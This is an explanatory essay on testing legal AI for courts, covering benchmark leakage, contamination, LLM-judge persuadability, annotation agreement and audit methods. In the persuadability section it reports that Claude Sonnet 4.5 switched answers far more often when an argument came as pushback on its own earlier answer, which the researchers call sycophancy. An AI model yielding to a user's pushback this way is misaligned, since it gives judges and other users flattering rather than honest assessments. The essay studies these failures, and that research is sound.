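| DeepSeek with five examples | 0.54 |
| Employment law specialists with the same text | About 0.51 |

The model could do fairly well using only the clues that gave away the outcome, but its performance hardly depended on them. Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use finished judgments if they check them for such clues.

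This may be too optimistic. Deleting "failed to" does not restore the evidence that the judge left out, so the retrained model was still categorising past judgments. The list of giveaways was also rough. A law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the LLM on only 53% of them. Some of the phrases may not be leaks. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" pushed the model towards predicting a win, but it sounds like part of an ordinary claim about unpaid wages, which a worker would make at the start of the case.

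The scores also don't show that the model understood employment law better than the specialists, who were law PhD students. The model had learned from 32,030 labelled claims and could pick up patterns in the wording of this tribunal's judgments and their summaries.

Leaks can be much cruder than this. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, examined tests built from the public court registries of five European countries. One task was to identify the form of a Dutch decision. A keyword search without an AI model got 96% right by looking for the names of the possible answers near the top of the document. When Ovcharov hid those names, one model's accuracy fell from 100% to 52%, about what guessing would achieve. Claude Sonnet 5 was almost unaffected, so a test with leaks can also hide differences between models.

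Predicting outcomes was much harder. Ovcharov gave models the facts sections of French decisions, mostly from the Cour de cassation, and asked them to choose among seven outcomes. Seven models were right between 30% and 41% of the time, while always choosing the most common outcome would have been right 32% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 beat all seven on a measure that corrects for lucky guesses, but it scored only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The facts also came from finished decisions, so the models were not forecasting.

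Giving a model more legal material does not always improve its predictions. In *AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), three LLMs predicted the results of US negligence appeals from the facts and history of each case. Adding the relevant precedents made little difference. When the researchers asked two of the models to summarise precedents from their citations, the summaries rarely contained more than the citations did. The researchers also added the court's own application of the law to the facts, but they regard that version as closer to extracting an outcome than predicting one. These models are now old, and newer ones may have learned the precedents better.

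### When the model has already read the judgment

LLMs bring another problem, which researchers call contamination. Courts publish their judgments, and developers train LLMs on huge amounts of public text, so the training data may include the judgment in a test case, along with news reports, commentary or a later appeal. Removing the ruling from the prompt does not undo that training. A high score may then reflect recall of the case rather than an ability to work out the result.

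Outsiders usually cannot check whether a closed model's training data included the test questions, but they can look for indirect signs. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax law, quizzed models with reworded versions of existing test questions to estimate how much the models had memorised. It also introduced a new set of artificial questions. New questions are less likely to be in the training data, but they may be simpler than the problems people bring to court.

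Keeping a test private helps only for a while. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted tests can reach later models indirectly, for example when developers train one model on another's output.

Medvedeva and McBride's preferred test would avoid both leaks and contamination. Researchers would collect documents from pending cases, record the model's forecasts, and wait for the courts to decide. Neither the researchers nor the model could have seen the judgments, because nobody would have written them yet. The drawback is that a slow court might take years to decide.

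### The same case with a different advocate

Most prediction tests give the model one account of the facts. In court, two parties argue about what the law requires, and one may argue much better than the other. A judge should listen to good arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tests how well LLMs do this.

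They chose 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The experiment then went as follows:

1. An LLM summarised the facts of each case and the central legal question.
2. Four other models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 1,200 arguments in total, covering both sides of every case.
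3. A model acting as judge received the facts, the question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and chose a winner.
4. The researchers repeated this about 24,000 times with 20 judge set-ups, which included large and small models with more or less time to reason.

Each advocate was randomly assigned to one side or the other. If the quality of the advocate made no difference, each would therefore win about half the time against any opponent. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from an even split:

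persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when one advocate always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair won about 58% to 70% of the time. In the most lopsided pairs, the more successful advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

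Some of this influence is legitimate, since a better argument should sometimes win. When Suttle and Lillis set a model to argue against itself and gave one side a summary of the arguments from the real case, that side won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. This suggests that the legal content mattered as well as the style. They did not test the arguments on human judges, so they did not show that LLMs are easier to sway than people. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100.

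The order of the arguments often seemed to affect who won, though it should not. The researchers reran the cases that had GPT-4o on one side and GPT-5.1 on the other, with the parties in the opposite order. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Whether order or chance caused the change makes little difference to the losing party. At the low end, chance may explain the changes. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer about 92% of the time at its higher reasoning setting, so two identical runs could disagree up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Randomness on that scale cannot explain the 58%, which came from GPT-5-nano at its lowest reasoning setting.

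GPT-5-nano's results also show how a single score can mislead, because low persuadability doesn't necessarily mean independence. At that setting, it had the lowest average persuadability of all 20 judges. But when the researchers showed it only an argument for the side it had not chosen, it abandoned its first answer 82% of the time. It seems to have been bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so neither advocate gained much. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in only about one in ten such trials, which looks more like a settled view.

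Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness. At its higher reasoning setting, it changed its answer 11% of the time when given only the opposing argument, but 55% of the time when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A judge who uses a chatbot to test a provisional view could get a different answer just by pushing back.

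These were hard cases, and the results fit the earlier finding that LLM judges seldom adopt a lawyer's planted error. A model can reject a plain mistake and still be swayed where the law allows two answers. If courts used such a model for hard cases, it could disadvantage people with poor advocates, and no test on neutral summaries would detect this.

### What a legal exam measures

Other tests ask legal questions instead of presenting cases to decide. The Colombian benchmark of October 2026 is one of the more careful ones. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialists edited and approved them. The final set covers ten areas of law, with 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 that need a written answer.

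The models did much better on the multiple-choice questions than on the written ones, but the two scores are not directly comparable. LLM judges compared each written answer with an expert's. Three-quarters of the correctness score was an F1 for the factual claims in the answer, and the rest reflected similarity in meaning. A partly right answer could therefore get a middling score, so the best score on the written questions, about 0.45, does not mean that 45% of the answers were right.

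The result also depends on who grades the answers. Manrique and colleagues had a legal team grade a sample without knowing which model had written each answer. The team judged that 41.8% would be useful to a practising lawyer, while another LLM judge rated only 8.8% useful. But the two ranked the models in almost the same order. An LLM judge may therefore be adequate for choosing between products, though not for deciding whether any of them is good enough for a court.

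Some of the errors would be hard for a court to catch:

- The models usually gave answers that addressed the question, but across 11,055 written answers, how relevant an answer was had almost no correlation (0.08) with how correct it was.
- Among the legal provisions the models cited, 45.2% were real but did not support the claim, and only 1.6% did not exist. Checking that a citation exists would miss nearly all of these errors.
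- When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best model's 90.5%.

The last result is a problem for Valvoda and colleagues' idea of limiting risk by using a variety of decision-makers. Models from different companies may make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

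The benchmark also had flaws. A few questions relied on a document that the models did not receive, and one answer option contradicted itself. Among the written questions, the models did worst on identifying who wrote a particular 2025 ruling, which they could not look up. A product that searches a reliable database therefore needs its own test.

### The court around the tool

*A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 papers on LLMs in law published since March 2023. It found that researchers often test models without considering the organisations, working habits and professional duties of the people who would use them. F1 was the most common measure, appearing in about 41% of the papers. Lawyers who took part in the studies mostly judged finished outputs, and few helped design the systems or the tests.

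How well a tool works depends partly on who uses it. In one study in the review, members of the public tried Google's Bard chatbot on a housing problem. People who were new to such tools treated it like a search engine, typing things like "Tenant rights", and got poor answers. A researcher with a carefully written prompt might have got a good answer from the same model, but a score based on that prompt would overstate how much help a tenant would get.

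The way researchers match answers to a key can also change a score. In another study, a model's precision was 35% when its answers had to match the key exactly and 81.2% when close matches counted. Lawyers can also disagree about what the key should contain. When experienced lawyers looked for conflicting clauses in contracts, they agreed little about which ones conflicted.

Kelsall and colleagues see benchmarks as a reasonable first way to screen out models that lack basic competence. But a passing score doesn't show how judges and clerks will use the tool's output. A judge may read a summary instead of the file, or a clerk may have ten minutes to check a chronology that needs an hour. The same error rate could therefore lead to more wrong decisions in a busy court than in a quiet one.

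### What a test needs before a court relies on it

A score supports a claim about court use only if the test resembles that use. For a tool that forecasts results or helps a judge reach them, the test should include:

1. A named user, a task and a stage of the case. A tool that advises Dana before she files a claim needs a different test from one that helps the judge after the hearing.
2. Only documents that this user would have at that stage, with nothing taken from the judgment.
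3. Cases decided after the model's training ended, and no access to anything published about them since.
4. Simple comparisons, such as always guessing the most common result, searching for keywords, and asking people to do the task with the same documents.
5. Repeated runs of each case, with the parties in a different order and with stronger and weaker arguments, to find out how often the result changes.
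6. Marking by several people who know the relevant law, including a check that each citation supports the point it is attached to. They should also be able to accept more than one good answer, since the official label may itself be wrong.
7. A trial with the court's own staff, prompts and time limits, using the version of the tool that the court will run. It should record what people did with the output as well as what the tool produced.

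Testers should also report results separately by type of case and by group. The third requirement is less important for a summarising tool, since a tester can compare each summary with the full file. The main question is whether a judge who reads the summary misses anything that a judge who reads the file would notice.

Courts are better placed than most researchers to run such tests. Watson and colleagues could not get the claim forms and employers' replies from the Employment Tribunal, but the tribunal has them. It could run a tool on pending cases, withhold the output from the judges, and compare the forecasts with the eventual decisions. If the supplier replaced the model in the meantime, the tribunal would have to start again with new cases, because the new model might have been trained on the judgments in the old ones.

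## Whose reading of the law is in the labels: the case for publishing annotation guidelines

A test score measures how often a tool's answers match the labels in a dataset, so it matters who chose those labels and how. Court records do not show whether a judge relied on a statute's wording or on its purpose, so an annotator has to decide. Two lawyers may decide differently, and a tool trained on one lawyer's labels will tend to repeat that lawyer's reading.

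Annotation guidelines are the written instructions that tell annotators what each label means and how to settle doubtful cases. The argument for publishing them runs like this:

1. A label for a legal concept records somebody's interpretation of the law.
2. A tool trained on such labels learns that interpretation, and a test based on them rewards tools that share it.
3. People outside the project cannot challenge the interpretation unless they can find out what it was.
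4. The guidelines, together with each annotator's own labels, are the best record of it.
5. So anyone who relies on the labels in public should publish both.

Public annotation guidelines are relatively scarce, according to *Structural Dilemmas and Developmental Pathways of Legal Argument Mining* (2026), a paper on software that finds arguments in legal texts. Leins and colleagues made a similar complaint about the Chinese sentencing dataset, which came with no information about the judges whose sentences served as labels.

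### From a pile of judgments to a label

Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) published the annotation guidelines for their study of Czech judges, *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*. The study tests the common claim that courts in Central and Eastern Europe are formalistic, meaning that they stick to the wording of rules and ignore purpose, fairness and consequences. Suppose a party has 15 days to appeal and files on day 16 because their lawyer was in hospital. A formalistic judge would reject the appeal, while a less formalistic one might accept it, citing the purpose of the deadline or the right of access to a court. Outside universities, the Czech Constitutional Court has repeatedly criticised other courts for excessive formalism, and a Slovak president blamed formalism for public frustration with justice.

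The team's dataset, MADON, consists of 272 decisions by the Czech Supreme Court and Supreme Administrative Court. Annotation projects like this usually have six steps, each of which involves a legal choice: choosing texts, writing guidelines, trying them out, labelling independently, measuring agreement and settling disagreements between annotators.

Choosing texts means deciding which decisions represent a court's work. Koref and colleagues drew random samples that reflected the mix of periods, areas of law and types of case. The samples included short procedural dismissals, and 43 of the 272 decisions contained no legal arguments. In a dataset of leading cases, judges would have appeared to argue much more.

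In their guidelines, the researchers defined eight types of argument and classed four as formalistic and four as non-formalistic. Arguments about what the legislature originally intended were hard to classify. German lawyers might see them as formalistic, while American textualists, who put the words of a statute first, reject legislative history. The researchers followed the scholarship on their own region and classed these arguments as non-formalistic. The choice made little difference because they were only 3% of the total.

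The team then tested the guidelines on more than 200 other decisions and revised them. Each revision settles a doubtful point for all later cases. Training annotators can have a similar effect. For *HKJudge* (2026), a dataset of Hong Kong judgments, researchers accepted annotators' work only once they matched more than 80% of the researchers' own labels. That keeps out careless annotators, but it could also keep out people who understand the task and read the judgments differently.

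In the main round of labelling, at least two people label each text without seeing each other's answers. Koref and colleagues employed four law students, led by a doctoral student. The students labelled whole paragraphs, counted each type of argument at most once per paragraph, and ignored arguments that the court rejected. Under the *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), a published manual for labelling Chinese judgments, annotators may not add personal rules as they go, and the team keeps a file of difficult issues.

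Next, the team measures how often the annotators agree. Finally, it settles their disputes and records one answer as correct, called the gold label. These two steps show how much of the law in a dataset is open to argument and who decided the disputed points.

### How often do lawyers agree?

Simple percentages overstate agreement, because two people who guessed would sometimes give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

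κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, provide a good example. They paired passages from French civil judgments with articles of the Civil Code and asked whether the court had applied the article without naming it. Two legal experts labelled all 1,015 pairs:

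| | Second expert: yes | Second expert: no |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: yes | 425 | 83 |
| First expert: no | 256 | 251 |

The experts agreed on 676 pairs, or 66.6%. The first said yes to 50.0% of the pairs and the second to 67.1%. If both had answered at random at those rates, they would both have said yes 33.6% of the time (0.500 × 0.671) and both said no 16.4% (0.500 × 0.329). Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.666 − 0.500) ÷ (1 − 0.500), or 0.33, which means the experts got only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

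In one disputed case, a court held that a copy of a credit offer was only a "beginning of proof in writing", a term from the Civil Code. The second expert thought the court was applying the Civil Code's rule. The first disagreed because consumer credit has its own code with its own rules of proof. Both had a reason, and a tool that searches for this kind of citation has to use one of the two readings.

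Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In a biomedical study, *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, two experts checked 51 statements. After they received written instructions, their raw agreement rose from 55% to 92%, but kappa rose only from 0.05 to 0.29. Almost all the statements were correct, so chance agreement was about 89%. Readers therefore need the raw counts as well as kappa.

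Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job and also works for more than two annotators:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

By Krippendorff's own rule of thumb, 0.80 or more is reliable, and scores from 0.667 up to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. Koref and colleagues used a version of alpha designed for stretches of text, and reported it for each half of the project:

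| Type of argument | What the judge relies on | Alpha, part 1 | Alpha, part 2 | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case law | A specific earlier decision | 0.95 | 0.94 | 707 |
| Doctrine | Textbooks and commentaries | 0.94 | 0.90 | 68 |
| Historical | What the lawmaker intended | 0.68 | 0.80 | 58 |
| Principles and values | Good faith, fundamental rights and the like | 0.76 | 0.65 | 311 |
| Teleological | The purpose of the rule | 0.63 | 0.65 | 315 |
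| Linguistic | The wording of the rule | 0.54 | 0.28 | 108 |
| Systemic | How the rule fits with other law | 0.35 | 0.42 | 208 |
| Practical consequences | What the ruling would lead to | 0.20 | 0.21 | 138 |

Annotators can easily spot a citation to an earlier case, but it is much harder for them to say whether a judge was weighing the consequences of a ruling or just mentioning them. Other projects show the same range. In *ANNOTARES* (2026), annotators marked the logical structure of German statutes and reached alphas of about 0.89 to 0.93. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two specialists in human rights law to highlight the facts that supported their predictions in European Court of Human Rights cases. Across 76 combinations of a case and a Convention article, the average kappa was 0.24. A court would therefore learn very little from one average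 score for a whole legal dataset, because the label it cares about may be the least reliable.

### How disagreement disappears

People who later use a dataset often cannot find out that its annotators disagreed. *I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023) examined datasets made for training legal software and found that all trace of disagreement had been removed from every one. The publications often gave little explanation of how the final labels were chosen. The review covered 29 publications, according to *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy, 2024).

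Van Dijck and colleagues looked at what happens while a team is removing the disagreement. Eight law students, in groups of two or three, labelled 200 provisions from EU regulations. The researchers then told them where they disagreed, but not what the others had chosen, and let them change their answers. Finally an arbiter, who was one of the researchers, went through the remaining conflicts. Alpha for five of the labels changed like this:

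| Label | First answers | After annotators' revision | After the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Obligation | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| If-then rule | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Power | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The students' revisions raised agreement for most labels. The big rise for prohibitions suggests that many of the first disagreements were slips, although each student had marked fewer than 15 prohibitions, so a few changes could shift the score a lot. Agreement on rights did not improve, and agreement on powers stayed far below any usual threshold. One difficulty was wording such as "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework", which can be read as an obligation on a country or as a power to make rules for other people.

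Van Dijck and colleagues concluded that the arbiter had probably imposed a personal reading of the guidelines as well as correcting mistakes, so the near-perfect scores in the last column do not mean that the law had become clear. A supplier that published only the 0.98 for prohibitions would mostly be reporting how thoroughly one person had edited the labels.

Annotators were not always consistent with themselves either. Each student labelled 20 of the provisions a second time. On if-then rules, one student's two sets of labels agreed slightly less than expected by chance (kappa −0.08), even though this student had agreed well with both colleagues in the main round. The sample is small, but the researchers think the inconsistency probably arose because more than one answer was justified.

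In the French study, a third expert settled the 339 disputed pairs, siding with the stricter first expert 73.5% of the time. In the final labels, 44% of the pairs are marked yes, a lower share than either of the first two experts gave. A model that gave the second expert's answers would get an F1 score of about 0.78 against the final labels, even though those labels automatically match the second expert wherever the first two agreed. A qualified lawyer would look like a mediocre tool, mainly for having a more generous idea of what it means to apply a rule.

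### Models do worse where experts disagree

Floro and colleagues recorded the disputes so they could check whether the same pairs were hard for models. Their best system, which combined four models, had an F1 score of 0.70. It produced 66 false positives, 45 of them on disputed pairs, which made up only a third of the dataset.

That comparison exaggerates the effect, because a wrong yes is possible only where the final label is no, and the third expert settled 93% of the disputes as no. A fairer comparison uses only the pairs with a final label of no. Among these, the system wrongly labelled 14.3% of the disputed pairs and 8.4% of the undisputed pairs as yes. Seven of the nine individual models that the researchers trained also made significantly more of these errors on disputed pairs.

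The models were no less confident on pairs the experts had disagreed about, and the gap between the combined system's confidence and its accuracy was about twice as large on those pairs. A clerk who checked only the answers marked as uncertain would therefore miss many of the errors.

One possible explanation is that the disputed passages are ambiguous; another is that they are difficult in some other way for both people and software. The researchers ruled out text length and overlap in wording, but could not determine which explanation was right. They had also chosen the pairs to be hard, keeping only those that an earlier model, OpenAI's o3, had marked as a yes. The results are still a good reason to report a tool's scores separately for agreed and disputed cases. Nobody can do that with the datasets Braun reviewed, because their makers removed the information about which cases were disputed.

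### How a definition produced a finding about Czech judges

Koref and colleagues report that linguistic arguments, the kind most closely associated with formalism, made up only 5.7% of the arguments in their dataset. Arguments from purpose and from principles together made up 32.3%. They concluded that the two Czech courts do not keep strictly to the text of the law, contrary to the usual view.

The 5.7% depends on a rule in the guidelines. To count as a linguistic argument, a passage had to discuss the wording of a provision, for example by analysing its grammar or calling it unambiguous, and not just cite it. Suppose one judge writes, "Under section 10, the appeal is out of time," and another writes, "The words 'within 15 days' leave no room for exceptions." Under this rule, only the second judge makes a linguistic argument, though both are equally strict.

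The researchers acknowledge that the share of linguistic arguments would be much higher if every reference to a statute counted as one. Linguistic arguments appeared in 108 paragraphs and case law in 707. By a rough calculation, if the looser rule added just 600 paragraphs, about one in fifteen of the 9,183 in the dataset, linguistic arguments would become the most common type, with 28% of the total. Courts cite statutes so routinely that this seems quite likely, and the same decisions could then support the claim that Czech judges draw on the text of the law more than on any other source of argument.

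The strict rule is defensible, because legal theorists distinguish interpreting a provision from citing it. But a judge who thinks a statute is clear may apply it without discussing its wording, which is arguably the most formalistic approach. The 5.7% figure therefore measures how often judges argue about the text, not how closely they follow it.

The annotators also judged each decision as a whole, considering which arguments were decisive, how much reasoning the court gave and whether it had avoided the merits on formal grounds. They classed 161 of the 272 decisions (59%) as formalistic. For the Supreme Court, the share was 64%. A newspaper could therefore use the same dataset to report accurately either that Czech judges rarely argue from the text or that most of their decisions are formalistic.

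Agreement on linguistic arguments was also low, so the arbiter's choices affected the count. Readers can check those choices because the team published its full guidelines and every annotator's labels alongside the final ones. A critic can look up the disputed passages, count only those that both annotators marked, or relabel the court decisions under a looser rule. Earlier studies of formalism in the region often published no manual or agreement figures, which made their claims much harder to test.

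The researchers want to apply their models to about 300,000 Czech decisions. Their best system for classifying whole decisions reached a macro-F1 of 0.838, but they tested it on only 29 decisions. A model that gets 25 of 29 right (86%) could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 95%. Counting rare arguments is even riskier. About 1.2% of the paragraphs contain a linguistic argument, so a model that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would add almost as many false examples as there are real ones. The researchers say they need more validation before they can rely on results at this scale.

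### Objections to publishing

Careful annotation takes a lot of time. The Czech project took more than 1,000 hours, including the pilots. Each student in the EU project trained for 4 to 8 hours a week over three months, then spent another 30 to 50 hours labelling. This is a good reason not to require several experts to label every text. But a team that already has guidelines can publish them with little extra work, and it can have a second expert label only a sample.

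Publishing the guidelines raises fewer privacy and copyright problems than publishing the texts or raw labels. Examples in the guidelines may come from sealed files, but the team can invent similar ones. In a small team, outsiders might work out who gave an unpopular answer, so it may be safer to publish very little about each annotator. Copyright can also stop a team from sharing the texts, as with *ChatGPT Unveils Its Limits* (2025), for which an Italian publisher let researchers use its judgments in that study only. Such a team could still release the guidelines and, if its licence allows, the labels listed by case number, so that anyone with access to the judgments could check the labels.

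Publishing the guidelines could also help people game a tool. The Czech guidelines include phrases that usually signal a type of argument, such as "unambiguously worded". If a court used a classifier to sort filings, lawyers could add the phrases that send a case where they want it. If a ministry scored judges for formalism, judges could mention a few principles to improve their scores. This objection applies mainly to tools in live use, because nobody can game a study of decisions already written. Secrecy is a poor defence for live tools, because law firms that file hundreds of cases could learn the patterns by trial and error, while a person with one case could not. A court would do better to publish the rules, keep some test cases secret, and check whether adding a stock phrase changes the result.

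A deeper objection is that no guidelines can make a vague legal concept precise. Koref and colleagues tried better definitions, more examples, merged labels and flowcharts, but agreement on their three weakest labels improved only modestly. They concluded that the concepts themselves were the problem. Most of the disagreements were reasonable, and clear mistakes were rare.

Xu and colleagues were more hopeful about their human rights cases, where they traced the disagreement mainly to missing information. The experts knew, for example, that an applicant had relied on Article 6 of the European Convention, but not which part of it, or whether this was the main complaint. Better instructions could supply such details. Some disagreement would remain, because the Convention's drafters deliberately used abstract language that courts could adapt to new situations.

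Both explanations can be right, for different labels. A revision round like the one in the EU study helps tell them apart. If agreement rises when annotators look again, they had probably made mistakes, but if it stays low after several rounds, the concept itself is probably contested. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a similar pattern outside law. After a pilot exposed gaps in the guidelines, five annotators almost never gave five different answers, and the remaining disputes were concentrated in borderline cases.

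This objection limits what guidelines can achieve, but it also strengthens the case for publishing them. If no wording can remove the choice, people need to know who made it and what the alternative was. The objection is also a reason not to force every dispute into a single answer. Koref and colleagues suggest keeping reasonable disagreements in the data, or training models on the annotators' separate labels. A court could go further and refuse to rely on a label that trained annotators barely agree on.

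### When an LLM does the labelling

Many teams now prompt an LLM to label texts. The prompt and the model's training together take the place of annotation guidelines. For most types of argument, the Czech guidelines contain a description, subtypes, signal phrases, typical and borderline examples, tips and a decision chart, while a prompt may be a few sentences long. The model still has to label doubtful cases, but nobody has written down the rules it uses.

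The French study shows how much can depend on those unwritten rules. Floro and colleagues used o3 to find candidate pairs for the experts, telling it to answer no if in doubt. That instruction is a legal choice of the same kind that divided their two experts. It answered yes for 4,206 of the 40,566 pairs it examined. The researchers selected 1,015 of these, and the final labels confirmed only 450, so o3 had read many pairs generously despite the strict prompt. The strictness does not seem to have made o3 miss many implicit citations, since the experts found none in a sample of 100 pairs it had rejected.

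The researchers then gave the 1,015 pairs to ten other LLMs, without worked examples. The share of yes answers ranged from 22% to 96% across the models. These were fairly small models, most of them now old, and the pairs were unusually hard, so current models might differ less. But with a range this wide, publishing a prompt without naming the exact model leaves out much of the rule.

More guidance can help, but not always enough. Two worked examples more than tripled the accuracy of Shastri and colleagues' model on allegations of jury discrimination. But when Koref and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 their annotation guidelines as a prompt, it did significantly worse than models they had fine-tuned on the students' labels. Llama 3.1 is now old, and a current model might follow long instructions better.

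In another approach, people correct the LLM's work. For *DLawBench* (2026), a test of how well models advise clients, an LLM drafted the labels from court opinions and legal annotators corrected them under written guidelines. This saves time, but annotators who see a plausible draft first may accept a label they would not have chosen on their own. The biomedical researchers hid their LLM's verdicts from the experts for this reason. A team can do the same with a sample of its texts and measure how often the experts and the model agree.

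Agreement between several LLMs does not replace this check, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM to evaluate or label material. They cover the model's version and date of use, the prompt, how the team chose and validated its criteria, what the criteria miss, and whose values they reflect. For legal labels, the question about values should also ask whose law the criteria reflect, because a model trained on text from many countries may apply a foreign meaning to a familiar term.

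### What to publish

A court, supplier or research team that relies on legal labels should publish:

1. A data statement. It should say where the texts came from, how the team chose them, which courts, years and languages they cover, what is missing, and what uses the dataset is suitable for. It should also say how many people labelled the texts, what legal training they had and in which country, who paid them, and whether they had any connection to the tool's owner.
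2. The final guidelines, including borderline examples, with a record of the changes made during the pilot rounds and the reasons for them.
3. Each annotator's separate labels, under a code number, from before and after any revision.
4. The agreement on each label at each stage, with raw counts as well as kappa or alpha.
5. The arbiter's role in the project, and how often the arbiter sided with each annotator.
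6. The tool's scores on agreed and disputed cases, with the number of cases behind each score.
7. For any public claim about judges, the result under at least one other reasonable definition.
8. If an LLM did any of the labelling, the full prompt, the exact model and settings, the dates, and a comparison with labels from experts who had not seen its answers.

If the law prevents a team from releasing the texts or the separate labels, the team can still publish the rest and let an outside auditor compare a sample of the labels with the original files.

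## How an outside audit is done, and what past audits found

An audit's findings depend largely on what the auditor gets to see. An auditor who has a tool's labels and the original files can check whose reading of the law the tool follows. One who can only submit cases to the tool cannot check this, but may still discover that it treats two identical defendants differently.

### Levels of access

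| What the auditor has | What it can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether answers change with irrelevant details, vary between runs or contain invented citations | Why this happens, and how courts use the answers |
| Documents | What the tool is for, what its output is supposed to mean and how the owner tested it | Whether the tool works as the documents describe |
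| Training data and labels | Which cases are missing, whose interpretation the labels record and whether test cases leaked into training | What the finished model does with new cases |
| The model itself | Which parts of a text drive an answer, and how the model behaves under pressure | What court staff ask it and what they do with the reply |
| Logs of use in court | What users typed, what the tool answered and what the judge then decided | What the judge would have decided without it |

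Researchers call outputs-only access "black-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be the minimum for any audit, because it produces evidence about the actual system and works with any kind of model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that rigorous audits need more. With the weights, auditors can mount stronger attacks on the model and fine-tune it to see what else it might do. With the developer's documents, data and internal test results, they can design tests aimed at likely weaknesses. Auditors should also state what access they had, since a finding of no bias is weaker evidence when the auditor saw only outputs.

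Auditors can avoid basic mistakes by reading official documents about a tool. Zilka and colleagues established from such documents that OGRS, a reoffending score used in pre-sentence reports to English courts, counts only proven reoffending, not arrests or pending prosecutions. An outside auditor who tested the score against arrest records would be judging it by the wrong standard.

A court that uses ChatGPT or Copilot doesn't have the model's weights or training data, but it may be able to give auditors the prompts, outputs and case files. These records are probably more useful than the weights for auditing summaries, because auditors can use them to see what the tool left out of real cases.

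### The main tests

Auditors can compare error rates between groups when they know the right answer. For a transcript, the right answer is in the recording. For a reoffending score, it is what the person later did, as far as the records show. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool marked as risky, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it marked as safe. A tool can make equally many mistakes about two groups, with mostly harmful false positives in one and mostly lenient false negatives in the other.

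Many judicial tasks have no agreed right answer. Auditors can then use paired texts, which differ only in a detail that should not matter. Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 bail cases and makes two versions of each, one with a defendant's name common in group A and one with a name common in group B. In 910 cases the tool gives both versions the same result. In 60 it recommends custody only for the defendant with the group A name, and in 30 only for the defendant with the group B name. McNemar's test uses just the cases where the result flipped:

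McNemar's statistic = (60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 900 ÷ 90 = 10

If the names made no difference, flips would go in each direction about equally often, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of audits. It would reach 10 in fewer than 2 of 1,000 audits, so this result is strong evidence of bias against group A. The statistic doesn't measure the size of the bias. Here the tool recommended custody for group A in 30 more cases out of 1,000, a difference of 3 percentage points. With the same proportions in only 100 cases, there would be 6 flips against group A and 3 in the other direction, the statistic would be 1, and the auditor could not tell the bias from chance.

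Names are an imperfect signal of race and sex, because they can also suggest age or social class. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, deals with this by running each case with two otherwise identical prompts. One states the patient's race and sex, and the other signals them only through the name. A court auditor could copy this design.

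Paired texts cannot reveal every kind of unfairness. If police stop one group more often, its members will have longer records, and a tool that relies on those records may treat them more harshly. Both versions of a paired text contain the same record, so the test would miss this. A comparison of error rates might detect it, unless uneven policing also skewed the later data.

Repeated runs show how far a result depends on chance. The auditor gives the tool the same case many times, using the court's own settings, and counts how often the answer changes. A few runs can easily miss a rare answer. If a model gives an unusual answer 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that it won't appear in ten runs (0.95¹⁰). The auditor would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

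Citations need two checks: whether the source exists, and whether it supports the point. An auditor who finds no invented citation in 300 randomly chosen outputs has not shown that the tool never invents one. The highest true rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from solving:

(1 − rate)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The answer is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of outputs checked gives a quick approximation, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 outputs with no invented citations. If a court produced 50,000 documents a year with the tool, a 1% rate would mean 500 with an invented citation. The second check takes longer but probably catches more, since the Colombian test found far more real provisions that did not support the claim than invented ones.

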